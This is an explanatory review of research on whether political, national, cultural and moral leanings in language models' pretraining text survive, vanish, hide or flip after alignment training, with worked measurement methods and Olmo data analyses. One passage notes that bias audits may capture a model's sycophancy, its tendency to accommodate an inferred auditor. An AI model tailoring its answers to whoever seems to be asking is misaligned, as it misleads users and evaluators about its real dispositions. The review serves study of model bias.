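# Political, Cultural and Value Leanings of Pretraining Data After Alignment Training

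## What are pretraining leanings, and what could alignment training do to them?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of text, much of it from the web, which is called *pretraining*. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, which is called *post-training* or alignment training.

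The people who wrote the pretraining text had politics, home countries, customs and moral convictions, and no web crawl collects these in even proportions. A model that learns to predict their writing can pick up the resulting tilts, which are called *pretraining leanings*. Researchers disagree about what alignment training does to them. The finished assistant might keep them, lose them, or develop different ones.

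### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, software splits documents into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or an opinion as fair. Lambert's *Lecture 1*, from a course on post-training, gives the usual amount of text as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

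Pretraining produces a *base model*, which behaves like autocomplete. When Lambert gives one the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list in a document might. Tülu 3, an assistant trained from the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

A base model can also write in many voices. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who can write many characters. Continuing a Barack Obama speech well requires some model of Obama, and continuing a forum quarrel well requires some model of everyone in it. The same base model can therefore argue for closed borders or for open ones. Its leaning, if it has one, shows in the views it tends to express when the prompt doesn't specify who is speaking.

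Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), or instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with exemplary answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now from a curated set of conversations. People write some of the answers and other language models generate many of them, and the model is trained on any opinions in the answers as well as their format.

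*Preference optimisation* typically follows. An annotator, either a person or another AI system, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, usually an adapted language model, to give higher scores to the answers people would be expected to prefer. They then train the assistant towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the annotators' choices. Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code, where politics seldom comes up. The resulting model is the *chat model*.

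Pretraining uses far more data than the later training stages. The stages are easy to compare in Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published the data for each one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists 4.05 terabytes of files for Olmo 3's pretraining, 3 gigabytes for supervised fine-tuning and 810 megabytes for DPO, which makes the pretraining files more than a thousand times the size of the fine-tuning files. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million examples for fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. The gap is smaller when measured in tokens across the whole Olmo 3 family. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives 45 billion tokens for post-training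 and 5.93 trillion for pretraining, so post-training still uses less than one percent as many tokens as pretraining.

A stage between pretraining and post-training, called *midtraining*, complicates any comparison of models before and after alignment. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a midtraining run on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, to which the developers deliberately added instruction data and worked reasoning. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on a fair amount of assistant-like writing before post-training officially starts.

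### What counts as a leaning

A leaning is a consistent tendency to favour one side, group, country or value over another. Some researchers call this "bias", but Ceron and colleagues avoid that word for political opinions because readers tend to take it to mean a fault that needs correcting. "Leaning" does not imply whether the tendency should be corrected.

A model shows a party-political leaning when it keeps siding with one camp. For example, it might agree that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week, and also take the left-wing side on taxes and policing. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) offers a useful test case for a national leaning. A military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace, the second country shoots it down, and the two governments give different accounts of why it was there. The model has to say which country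 acted more justifiably. If it sides with the same country after the two swap roles, it is favouring that country rather than applying a principle about airspace.

Cultural leanings are often harder to spot because they tend to lie in what an answer assumes. A user might ask whether a grown daughter should accept a job abroad when her parents need her at home. One model might start from her independence and another from her duty to her parents, and either might do so regardless of where the user lives. A moral leaning concerns which considerations count at all. Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, separates concerns such as care and fairness from concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) applied the theory to language models. In its terms, a model that judges a story about flag-burning only by whether anyone got hurt gives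 a lot of weight to care and very little to loyalty.

Consistency matters in the definition because models can be sensitive to wording. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday choices rather than politics, but its distinction is useful here too. The researchers ask a model to choose a random popular butterfly, then ask which well-known butterfly should go on the front of a birthday invitation. They call a bias deep if the favourite answer keeps returning across many such scenarios, and shallow if it appears only under the original wording. Similarly, a political answer that appears only under some phrasings is weak evidence of a leaning.

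A factual error is easy to confuse with a leaning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) contrast "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which calls for a judgement, with a question about the current immigration rate, which has a right answer. A model that gives the wrong rate has made a mistake. Its mistakes begin to suggest a leaning only if they keep erring in the same direction, for example if its migrant numbers are always too high.

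Refusing to answer is a separate case, because a model that declines to discuss immigration has taken no side. But uneven refusals are a leaning, even though no single refusal expresses an opinion. For example, a chat model is leaning if it writes a speech for tighter borders but declines to write one against them.

### Four things that can happen to a leaning

Suppose a researcher asks a base model 100 times, in varied wordings, whether a country should restrict immigration. In this invented example, 60 of the continuations favour restriction, 20 oppose it and 20 stay neutral, so the base model leans towards restriction. The researcher then asks the chat model built on it the same question. She also tests the chat model indirectly by having it grade two equally good student essays, one for restriction and one against, without asking for its view.

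| Fate of the leaning | Direct answers from the chat model | Grades for the two essays |
|---|---|---|
| It *survives* | Most favour restriction, in more polished prose | The essay for restriction gets the better grade |
| Training *neutralises* it | Most set out both sides | Equal |
| Training *masks* it | Most set out both sides | The essay for restriction still gets the better grade |
| Training *redirects* it | Most oppose restriction | The essay against restriction gets the better grade |

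Asking a model direct questions is not enough to distinguish the second row from the third. Research on prejudice has the same problem, so *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) separates explicit bias from implicit bias. A model may have learned to be careful when a prompt states a person's race, but not when the prompt only implies it, for instance through dialect.

A model can also look neutral on average without giving neutral answers. One chat model might give a hundred answers that each weigh both sides, while another gives fifty for restriction and fifty against. On a scale from minus one to plus one, both average zero, but a person who asks once gets a balanced reply from the first model and a partisan one from the second. Bhatia and colleagues distinguish these cases by recording the *stance* of each answer as support, neutral or oppose, and describing a model's value on a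 topic by the average probability of each stance.

Bladon and Bent point out that a neutral-looking base model may have no preference, or may have one that the question fails to bring out. If the chat model then takes a clear side, post-training has either created a leaning or exposed one. Such cases are closest to redirection, but that classification is uncertain because the base model may already have had the leaning.

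The four outcomes are also matters of degree. A leaning can survive in a weaker form, or in a stronger one if post-training makes a model give the same answer more often. Leanings within one model can have different outcomes. For example, the same training could reverse a model's view of immigration and leave its assumptions about family life unchanged.

### Two rival expectations

One view is that a model's political leanings come from its pretraining text. The best-known source of this view is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* after turning a large base model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. They concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Extended to politics, the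 idea is that post-training polishes the style of a model's answers and makes them more consistent, but the side they take comes from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues adopt a version of this as a working hypothesis, except where developers deliberately try to change a model's views.

Critics of the hypothesis object that words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too loose to test, and that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more post-training than Zhou and colleagues used. Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to defend the hypothesis by making it precise. They measure a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on it, and restate the hypothesis as the claim that access to a pretrained model makes that program very short for many difficult tasks.

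Their version also shows why a claim about a model's knowledge may not extend to its politics. A model needs a vast amount of text to learn what the immigration debate is about, but hardly any information to pick a side. A small amount of training could therefore reverse its answer without changing anything it knows about immigration. So the superficial alignment hypothesis could be right about knowledge but explain very little about where the opinions come from.

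The competing view is that post-training determines a model's political leanings. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) raised this possibility early on, but cautioned that its analysis could not determine which training phase was responsible. Bladon and Bent argue that post-training sets national leanings, contrary to what they describe as the general assumption that models inherit their biases from the pretraining corpus.

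Alignment training can have these effects even if the developer doesn't intend them. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that its guidelines told the people who rated ChatGPT's answers not to favour any political group, and describes any biases that emerge anyway as "bugs, not features". A developer can choose a direction, but a slant can also come from the annotators' tastes or from example answers written by another model.

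The two expectations lead to different predictions that can be tested. If pretraining text determines a chat model's leaning, two chat models with the same base should lean alike even when their fine-tuning data differ, and the base model should already show that leaning. If post-training determines it, base models from different developers could lean much the same way while the assistants built on them lean differently, and changing the fine-tuning data should be enough to change which side an assistant leans toward. Masking fits neither expectation neatly, because the leaning from the text remains but later training determines whether it shows in answers to plain questions.

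Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, suggest that pretraining teaches the model a large cast of characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In their account, training on a given answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it. If that is right, a developer who rewards careful, courteous answers could also be giving the assistant whatever politics the pretraining text associates with people who write that way, even if none of the post-training examples are political.

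The disagreement matters because a developer who wants a less slanted assistant needs to know whether to filter terabytes of web text or rewrite a few gigabytes of examples, and a regulator who wants disclosure needs to know which of those datasets to ask for. It also matters to users. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13 percent of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to help decide how to vote.

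## How can a leaning be measured in a base model and a chat model alike?

To find out how post-training affected a leaning, a researcher has to measure it in both the base model and the chat model. Most tests rely on the model answering a question, but a base model may instead continue the text, for example with a second survey question.

Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, asked Llama 3.1 and OLMo models political questions and told them to reply "yes" or "no". In the base versions, the ten most likely next tokens usually included neither word. The models replied in the right form once the researchers put 60 answered questions before the one being tested. But the OLMo base model then replied "no" all 1,222 times, including to the statements on the free market and on redistribution, so its replies showed a preference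 for the word "no" and revealed nothing about its economic leaning.

A neutral result is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a base model's leaning towards restricting immigration is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, but only 30 percent of its continuations respond to the question and the rest choose "agree" or "disagree" at random. Its measured score will be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which looks close to neutral. If post-training then teaches the model how to answer questions and nothing else, the score rises to 0.4, and the researcher wrongly concludes that post-training created the leaning.

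### Survey answers from base models

The random part can be very large. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested more than thirty models on ten statements from the European Values Study, such as "Work is a duty towards society", with five possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Each model received each statement in 5,760 versions, covering every combination of 8 languages, all 120 orders of the answers, letters or numbers as labels, and three ways of ending the prompt. The paper measured how often a model gave its own most common answer, which would be 20 percent of the time if it picked at random.

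| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.9% | 25.1% |

The order of the options explains much of this. In Llama 3.1 70B, knowing the order gave 0.93 bits of information about the base model's answer, but only 0.20 bits about the tuned model's. The maximum possible with five answers is 2.32 bits. The Gemma row shows that instruction tuning doesn't guarantee steady answers.

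*Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 1,235 opinion questions and eight models, each in a base and a tuned version. A base model's answer could switch sides after changes to the answer scale that a person would ignore. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half. So post-training changes how well a survey works on a model, as well as any opinions it is meant to measure.

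### Political questionnaires

Much of the early evidence on chat models comes from the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website uses an unpublished formula to turn the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, one for economic left versus right and one for libertarian versus authoritarian views.

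In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of the studies used prompts that pressed the model to pick an answer. The researchers then gave the test to ten chat models without that pressure. Three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and even the most compliant model did not choose one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of the replies that chose no option, 63 percent gave arguments for both sides.

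Forced answers also depended on small changes in wording. Across ten paraphrases of the opening question, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and a Mistral model to 14. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" a proposition, moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger shift than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart. Both models still scored in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout.

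The models in that study are now several generations old, but newer work has confirmed the problem and found a further one. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ran the test 2,693 times on four small chat models and on versions they had fine-tuned further. They fine-tuned on four political datasets and four neutral ones, including one of film reviews. The wording of the prompt made a large difference to the results, but technical settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, made little. Fine-tuning changed between 27 and 60 percent of answers, depending on the model, and political text did not shift the scores more reliably than neutral text. A changed score after training is therefore weak evidence that the training data had any political content.

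*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) extended the test to eight open-weight models and 14 languages. The larger models still usually scored as left-libertarian, but their coordinates varied with the test language, especially on the economic axis, which has only 18 questions. A model's general leaning therefore seems more reliable than its exact coordinates.

Even the direction of a leaning may not carry over to another kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and asked nine leading ones to vote in 48 real Swiss referenda. Models that looked left of centre on abstract questions voted most like the centrist parties. Two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. They were averse to change, which a left-right scale does not measure.

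Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) also raise an older complaint about the quiz itself in *Only a Little to the Left*. Its makers have published little about how they developed it, and it includes irrelevant items, such as one on whether astrology explains things accurately. The researchers added statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, but a base model can still fail to answer them.

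### Many wordings, one score

A researcher can use many wordings if one is unreliable. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) collected 239 statements from voting advice applications (websites that match voters with parties) in seven European countries. Each statement came in six forms: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. Each form went into 12 prompts, and the model answered every prompt 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement (6 × 12 × 30).

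A simple way to summarise so many answers is the stance score

S = (A − D) / (A + D),

where A is the number of answers that agree with the original statement and D the number that disagree. Agreeing with a negated statement counts as disagreeing with the original. If 1,512 answers agree and 648 disagree, then S = (1,512 − 648) / 2,160 = 0.4. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means an even split.

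The formula ignores neutral answers, so another 2,160 replies that weigh both sides would leave S at 0.4. Faulborn and colleagues count neutral answers in the denominator, which would lower the score to 0.2. Their version is better for chat models, which often decline to take a side.

Yes-saying can also distort the score. A model that agrees with everything should score 0, but because only two of the six forms here reverse the meaning, it would score (1,440 − 720) / 2,160 = 0.33, nearly as much as the leaning in the example. To prevent this, the average has to give original and reversed wordings equal weight. Ceron and colleagues instead interpreted only the statements on which a model passed every test, including reversing its answer when the meaning was reversed. The largest models passed most often. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) uses the same statements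 and also checks each model's robustness before interpreting its opinions.

The number of wordings needed is unclear, because models react to details few people would think to vary. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 paraphrases per question and found that answers could shift with whether "God" was capitalised or how "organisation" was spelled.

Averaging also does not remove an error that all the wordings share. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that a score from a single prompt mixes the model's own disposition with the slant of the questions and the model's tendency to accommodate whoever seems to be asking. Paraphrases of a survey question still sound like a survey. If post-training makes a model more accommodating, its score could change even if its default views stay the same.

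### Forced choice and log-odds

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities can end the prompt just before the answer and compare the probabilities of the two permitted words. The usual measure is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.30, the log-odds are ln(0.60 / 0.30) = 0.69. Zero means no preference, and a negative value means that "no" is more likely.

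Comparing the log probabilities of two opposing continuations works on base and chat models, and it can detect a preference too slight to change the answer. But it can also make a preference seem clear when the model is very unlikely to produce either continuation. Probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0003 differ by 0.69 in natural log, the same as 0.6 and 0.3, even though the model puts more than 99.9 percent of its probability on other continuations.

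A preference for whichever option comes first is easier to deal with, by asking the question in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose the log-odds for restricting immigration are 1.5 when that option comes first and −0.9 when it comes second. The average, 0.3, estimates the leaning, and the option's position shifts the log-odds by 1.2 in either direction. Bladon and Bent swap the roles of two countries in their test of national leanings for a similar reason. Swapping doesn't help when the most likely first token disagrees with the answer the model goes on to write, which Labat and colleagues note sometimes happens.

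Forcing a choice can also produce a preference that the model wouldn't otherwise express. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) revisited an experiment in which GPT-4o seemed to value lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when given a midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries.

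Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the format produced the ranking. It could also be masking, if post-training taught GPT-4o to choose the even-handed option whenever one is available. Varying the wording and order of the forced choices could distinguish the two, since a masked leaning should keep favouring the same countries.

Khan and colleagues' broader results give some reason to distrust the survey format. They gave five chat models 180 survey questions and changed only the direction of the scale, or whether the model had to reply with a number or text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A cultural difference of that size between a base model and a chat model could therefore be a formatting effect. Khan and colleagues don't conclude that such surveys are worthless, and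 they allow that models may give stable answers in narrower settings.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Haller and colleagues put 60 questions from a voting advice questionnaire in the prompt, along with one Swiss politician's answers, and had the model predict the same politician's next answer. They repeated this for elected members of parliament with varied views, and defined bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of politicians who said yes. If the model's average is 55 percent and 48 percent of the politicians said yes, the bias is 7 percentage points.

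The examples make it possible to measure base models, and they make chat models' scores more consistent. Across 50 paraphrases, the bias score of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a standard deviation of 16.2 points with the examples and 23.3 without them. The figure for its base version was 4.6. The OLMo base model varied least, at 1.9 points, but this was because it always answered no, so a stable score does not guarantee that the score is meaningful.

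The choice of examples also affects the scores. When Haller and colleagues replaced the politicians' answers with random ones, the smaller models' scores stayed about as stable, but some switched sign. The method therefore measures how a model departs from a particular population in a particular context, which may differ from what the model writes when a user asks a question without that context.

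### Perplexity

Another approach is to drop the questions and measure how well a model predicts political texts that people have already written. *Perplexity* is the standard measure. For a text of L tokens to which the model assigns the probability P,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P).

For example, a model might be tested on two four-token sentences from rival manifestos. If it gives the tokens of the first sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The base-2 logarithm of the product is −8, or −2 per token, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the tokens of the second sentence have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16, their product is 1/4,096 and the average logarithm is −3 per token. The perplexity is then 8, which means that the second sentence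 is harder for the model to predict.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, compare a model's perplexity on different parties' texts. They use this method because it doesn't require the model to answer questions, so it works on both base and chat models. Among other controls, they matched the lengths of the parties' texts, because later words in a long text are easier to predict. Models also split text into tokens differently, so perplexities can't be compared across model families.

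Post-training can increase the number of bits a model needs to encode speeches from every party. With Gemma 3 4B, an average speech by Portugal's Socialist Party took 636 bits to encode in the base model and 902 in the tuned one. Comparisons between base and tuned models should therefore use the gaps between parties or the parties' ranking.

The larger problem is that low perplexity shows that a text is predictable, not that the model agrees with it. A model might easily predict a party's slogan because opponents quote it so often. Fine-tuning could also reverse a chat model's answers about immigration while barely affecting how well it predicts manifestos. If the ranking of parties stays the same after post-training, the model has kept its familiarity with their language, but its opinions may have changed.

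### Free answers and stance classifiers

The test closest to ordinary use lets the model write freely, and a second model then labels each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Röttger and colleagues asked for blog posts and opinion pieces on the 62 propositions and had GPT-4 label them. Its labels matched human labels at least 99 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This suggests that the free-text format itself encourages disagreement.

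Labelling answers can be difficult. Faulborn and colleagues collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, some of them base models, and found that an off-the-shelf classifier labelled them poorly. They then trained it on 1,320 hand-labelled answers and kept only the labels in which it had at least 90 percent confidence, which removed about a third of the data. On the remaining data, it reached an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, of 0.93 out of 1. If a base model's rambling answers are harder to label than a chat model's, such a filter will discard more of them, and the comparison will rest on the base model's most assistant-like answers.

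### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should get the same prompts, including any worked examples. Chat models normally receive questions inside special conversation markers that a base model may rarely have seen. If only the chat model gets the markers, a difference between the models' answers could come from the markers or from the training. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing the chat model with and without the markers.

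The researcher should also test a version of each statement with the opposite meaning, and present each list of options in reverse order as well. The researcher should report how much probability falls on valid answers for each model. If that share is 90 percent in the chat model and 2 percent in the base model, their log-odds are not comparable, even if they look similar. The results of Kamal and colleagues suggest a further control: fine-tuning the same model on neutral text and measuring how much the score changes.

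A neutral result from a base model means little unless the same test can detect a leaning that is known to exist. A researcher could train a copy of the model on openly partisan text, or begin the prompt with a partisan speech, and check whether the score moves. If the score stays near zero, the test is failing to detect the leaning.

Haller and colleagues' data allow a check of this kind, because the model should be able to predict a politician's answer from the 60 before it. On redistribution, the Llama 3.1 70B base model was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for always guessing the more common answer, so its near-neutral bias of 3.4 points is fairly credible. On state security, it was right only 27 percent of the time, well below the 55 percent from always guessing the more common answer, so its bias of 8.2 points is much harder to interpret.

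## What politics does pretraining text contain, and do models mirror it?

Researchers can test whether a model mirrors the politics of its pretraining data by sampling documents from the corpus, labelling their politics and comparing the result with the model's answers. This requires access to the training text, which few developers publish. Ceron and colleagues therefore studied open models, first Olmo 2 and then Olmo 3, and labelled the data from each training stage. They also included two pretraining corpora from other developers, the Pile (used to train the Pythia models) and RefinedWeb (used to train Falcon 2).

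### How much of the text leans left or right?

These corpora are too large to label in full, so the researchers drew random samples, mostly of about 200,000 documents. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection. They excluded code datasets and non-English documents. When they doubled an early Olmo 2 sample from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, the left-leaning share moved only from 4.1 to 4.3 percent, so sampling error is a minor concern.

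A language model then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covers both non-political text and political text that takes no clear side. The results for Olmo 2 and the two other corpora were as follows.

| Dataset | Training stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | Olmo 2 pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | Olmo 2 midtraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
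| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT data | Olmo 2 supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| DPO data | Olmo 2 preference optimisation | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The later analysis of Olmo 3 used a new classifier and found smaller gaps. Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus, was 3.84 percent left-leaning and 2.17 percent right-leaning. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 across the pretraining data, and was 6.28 in the fine-tuning data and 4.46 in the preference data.

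The post-training data contain proportionally less political text than the pretraining data, but that text is more lopsided. Its share of the data is a poor guide to how much it could influence a model. The Olmo 2 fine-tuning sample held 2,863 left-leaning documents and 242 right-leaning ones, which together are about three times as many as in Zhou and colleagues' entire fine-tuning set.

### Could the classifier have produced the imbalance?

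Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on 4,434 articles from 94 popular American news outlets, which experts had rated from very left to very right. The Olmo 3 classifier, which combined labels from two language models, recognised 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. If it misses left-leaning web pages at a similar rate, the real imbalance is larger than reported.

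Mistakes on neutral documents could skew the results the other way, and they matter more because well over 90 percent of the pretraining documents are neutral. The classifier for Olmo 2 wrongly labelled 14.1 percent of neutral news articles as left and 5.5 percent as right. That ratio of 2.6 to one is about the same as the imbalance in its labels for the pretraining corpora. It must make far fewer such mistakes on ordinary web text, since it labelled only about 6 percent of Dolma as political, and the neutral documents are mostly things like casual conversation, programming exercises and medical research. But if a large part of that 6 percent were mislabelled neutral text, a balanced corpus could have produced much the same figures.

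A second check avoids this problem by classifying documents by publisher rather than content. In three of the pretraining datasets, between 79.9 and 85.9 percent of the documents from outlets with a known leaning came from left-leaning outlets. However, most of the outlets on the list lean left. When the researchers in the Olmo 2 analysis compensated by giving more weight to documents from the rarer right-leaning outlets, the left-leaning share fell to between 59 and 65 percent. A list of popular outlets probably also misses more of the right-leaning text, since much of it comes from blogs and small sites. It therefore seems fairly certain that the imbalance is toward the left, at least by American standards, but its size is uncertain.

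### Where each side's text comes from

Much of the political text on both the left and the right comes from blogs, and BlogSpot and WordPress are the largest sources. The two sides' other sources are rather different. On the left, the biggest news sources in the Olmo 2 corpora are *The Guardian* and HuffPost, with less text from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. On the right, Dolma has some text from *National Review*, *The Telegraph* and *The Spectator*, but more from online communities and sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall.

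The difference is wider in Dolmino, the midtraining set, whose developers filtered more strictly for quality. Among its main sources, established news outlets supply 14 percent of the left-leaning documents and 1 percent of the right-leaning ones. Nearly all the right-leaning text comes from blogs, and its other sources include Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, a fundamentalist Christian organisation. A model trained on this mixture gets the left's case largely from professional journalists and the right's largely from bloggers. This could matter if developers later reward an assistant for sounding careful and well informed, though Ceron and colleagues did not test that.

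Left-leaning and right-leaning documents often cover the same subjects. On climate, the right-leaning documents stress economic stability, national sovereignty and doubts about rapid regulation, while the left-leaning ones stress urgency and scientific authority. On food and animals, the right-leaning documents favour personal responsibility and market-based conservation, while the left-leaning ones focus on suffering and promote plant-based diets.

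The political text in post-training data differs from that in pretraining data. One of the most common topics in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data has keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", and it isn't among the most common topics in Dolma 3. This suggests that in some of the political content, the assistant is politely declining to generalise about a group. A classifier may label such an answer left-leaning, even though a developer might consider it a safety example.

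### Comparing the text with the answers

A model doesn't necessarily adopt the views of a left-leaning corpus, so Ceron and colleagues also compared the two issue by issue. They gave the models the 239 voting advice statements from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, computed the stance score S for each one, and grouped the statements under eight policy issues. A model's score on an issue is an average of its statement scores, weighted by the strength of each answer. For example, if agreeing with either of two statements means supporting welfare, a model might score 0.8 on one and −0.2 on the other. Its score on the issue would be (0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, while a plain average would give 0.3.

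For the text, a second classifier judged whether each left- or right-leaning document supported or opposed each policy. The score uses the same formula as S, with documents in place of answers. The paper's counts for the Olmo 2 data give these scores:

| Policy | Left-wing position | Dolma | SFT data | DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | Support | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| International cooperation | Support | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
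| Environmental protection | Support | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | Support | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Law and order | Oppose | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
| Free markets and deregulation | Oppose | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Budget cuts and spending restraint | Oppose | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.78 |
| Restrictions on migration | Oppose | −0.17 | −0.67 | −0.36 |

After supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, Olmo 2 clearly favoured welfare, international cooperation, environmental protection and a liberal society. It opposed free-market policies, budget cuts and restrictions on migration, and stayed close to neutral on law and order. The base model took the same sides, but its scores were weak. The Olmo 3 results were very similar. The base versions of Falcon 2 and Pythia also took mostly the same sides, except that Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration.

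Ceron and colleagues compared the models with their training text using Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Across pairs of models and datasets, r averaged 0.87 in the Olmo 2 analysis and 0.88 in the Olmo 3 analysis. In the Olmo 2 analysis, r was already 0.88 between Dolma and the base model, and rose only to 0.93 between the DPO data and the model after DPO. The researchers take this as a sign that pretraining had already set the direction of the leaning.

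### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per policy. By the standard formula, a single correlation of 0.88 from eight points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation was 0.66, which is not statistically significant with only eight policies.

The way the policies are named also raises the correlation. The left supports four of them and opposes the other four, and all three datasets in the table above take the left-wing side on all eight. A hypothetical model that leaned left equally strongly on every issue would have a correlation of 0.93 with Dolma, even though Dolma's lean varies by issue. Most of the reported correlation could therefore mean only that the text and the model both lean left. A model that leaned furthest left on the same issues as its text would be stronger evidence of mirroring.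 The results on law and order hint at this, since Dolma and the post-trained models are both close to neutral there, but Dolma is almost as close to neutral on migration, where the models take a clearer side.

If models mirror their training text, a model should also match its own corpus better than another model's, but the corpora are too alike to test this. Across the eight issues, the stances of the four pretraining datasets in the Olmo 3 analysis correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, even though different developers collected and filtered them. Olmo would therefore match the Pile about as well as it matches Dolma. This similarity between corpora may also help explain why models from different companies have similar politics.

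It is also hard to tell which training stage shaped a chat model's politics. The scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.93 between Dolma and the SFT data, so a chat model that resembles one will resemble the other. In the Olmo 3 data, stances were significantly stronger in the fine-tuning text than in the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and in the preference data on three. Because the pretraining and fine-tuning data both lean left, we would expect a left-leaning assistant whichever stage had more influence. If the fine-tuning data had leaned right, the chat model's politics would have shown which stage that was.

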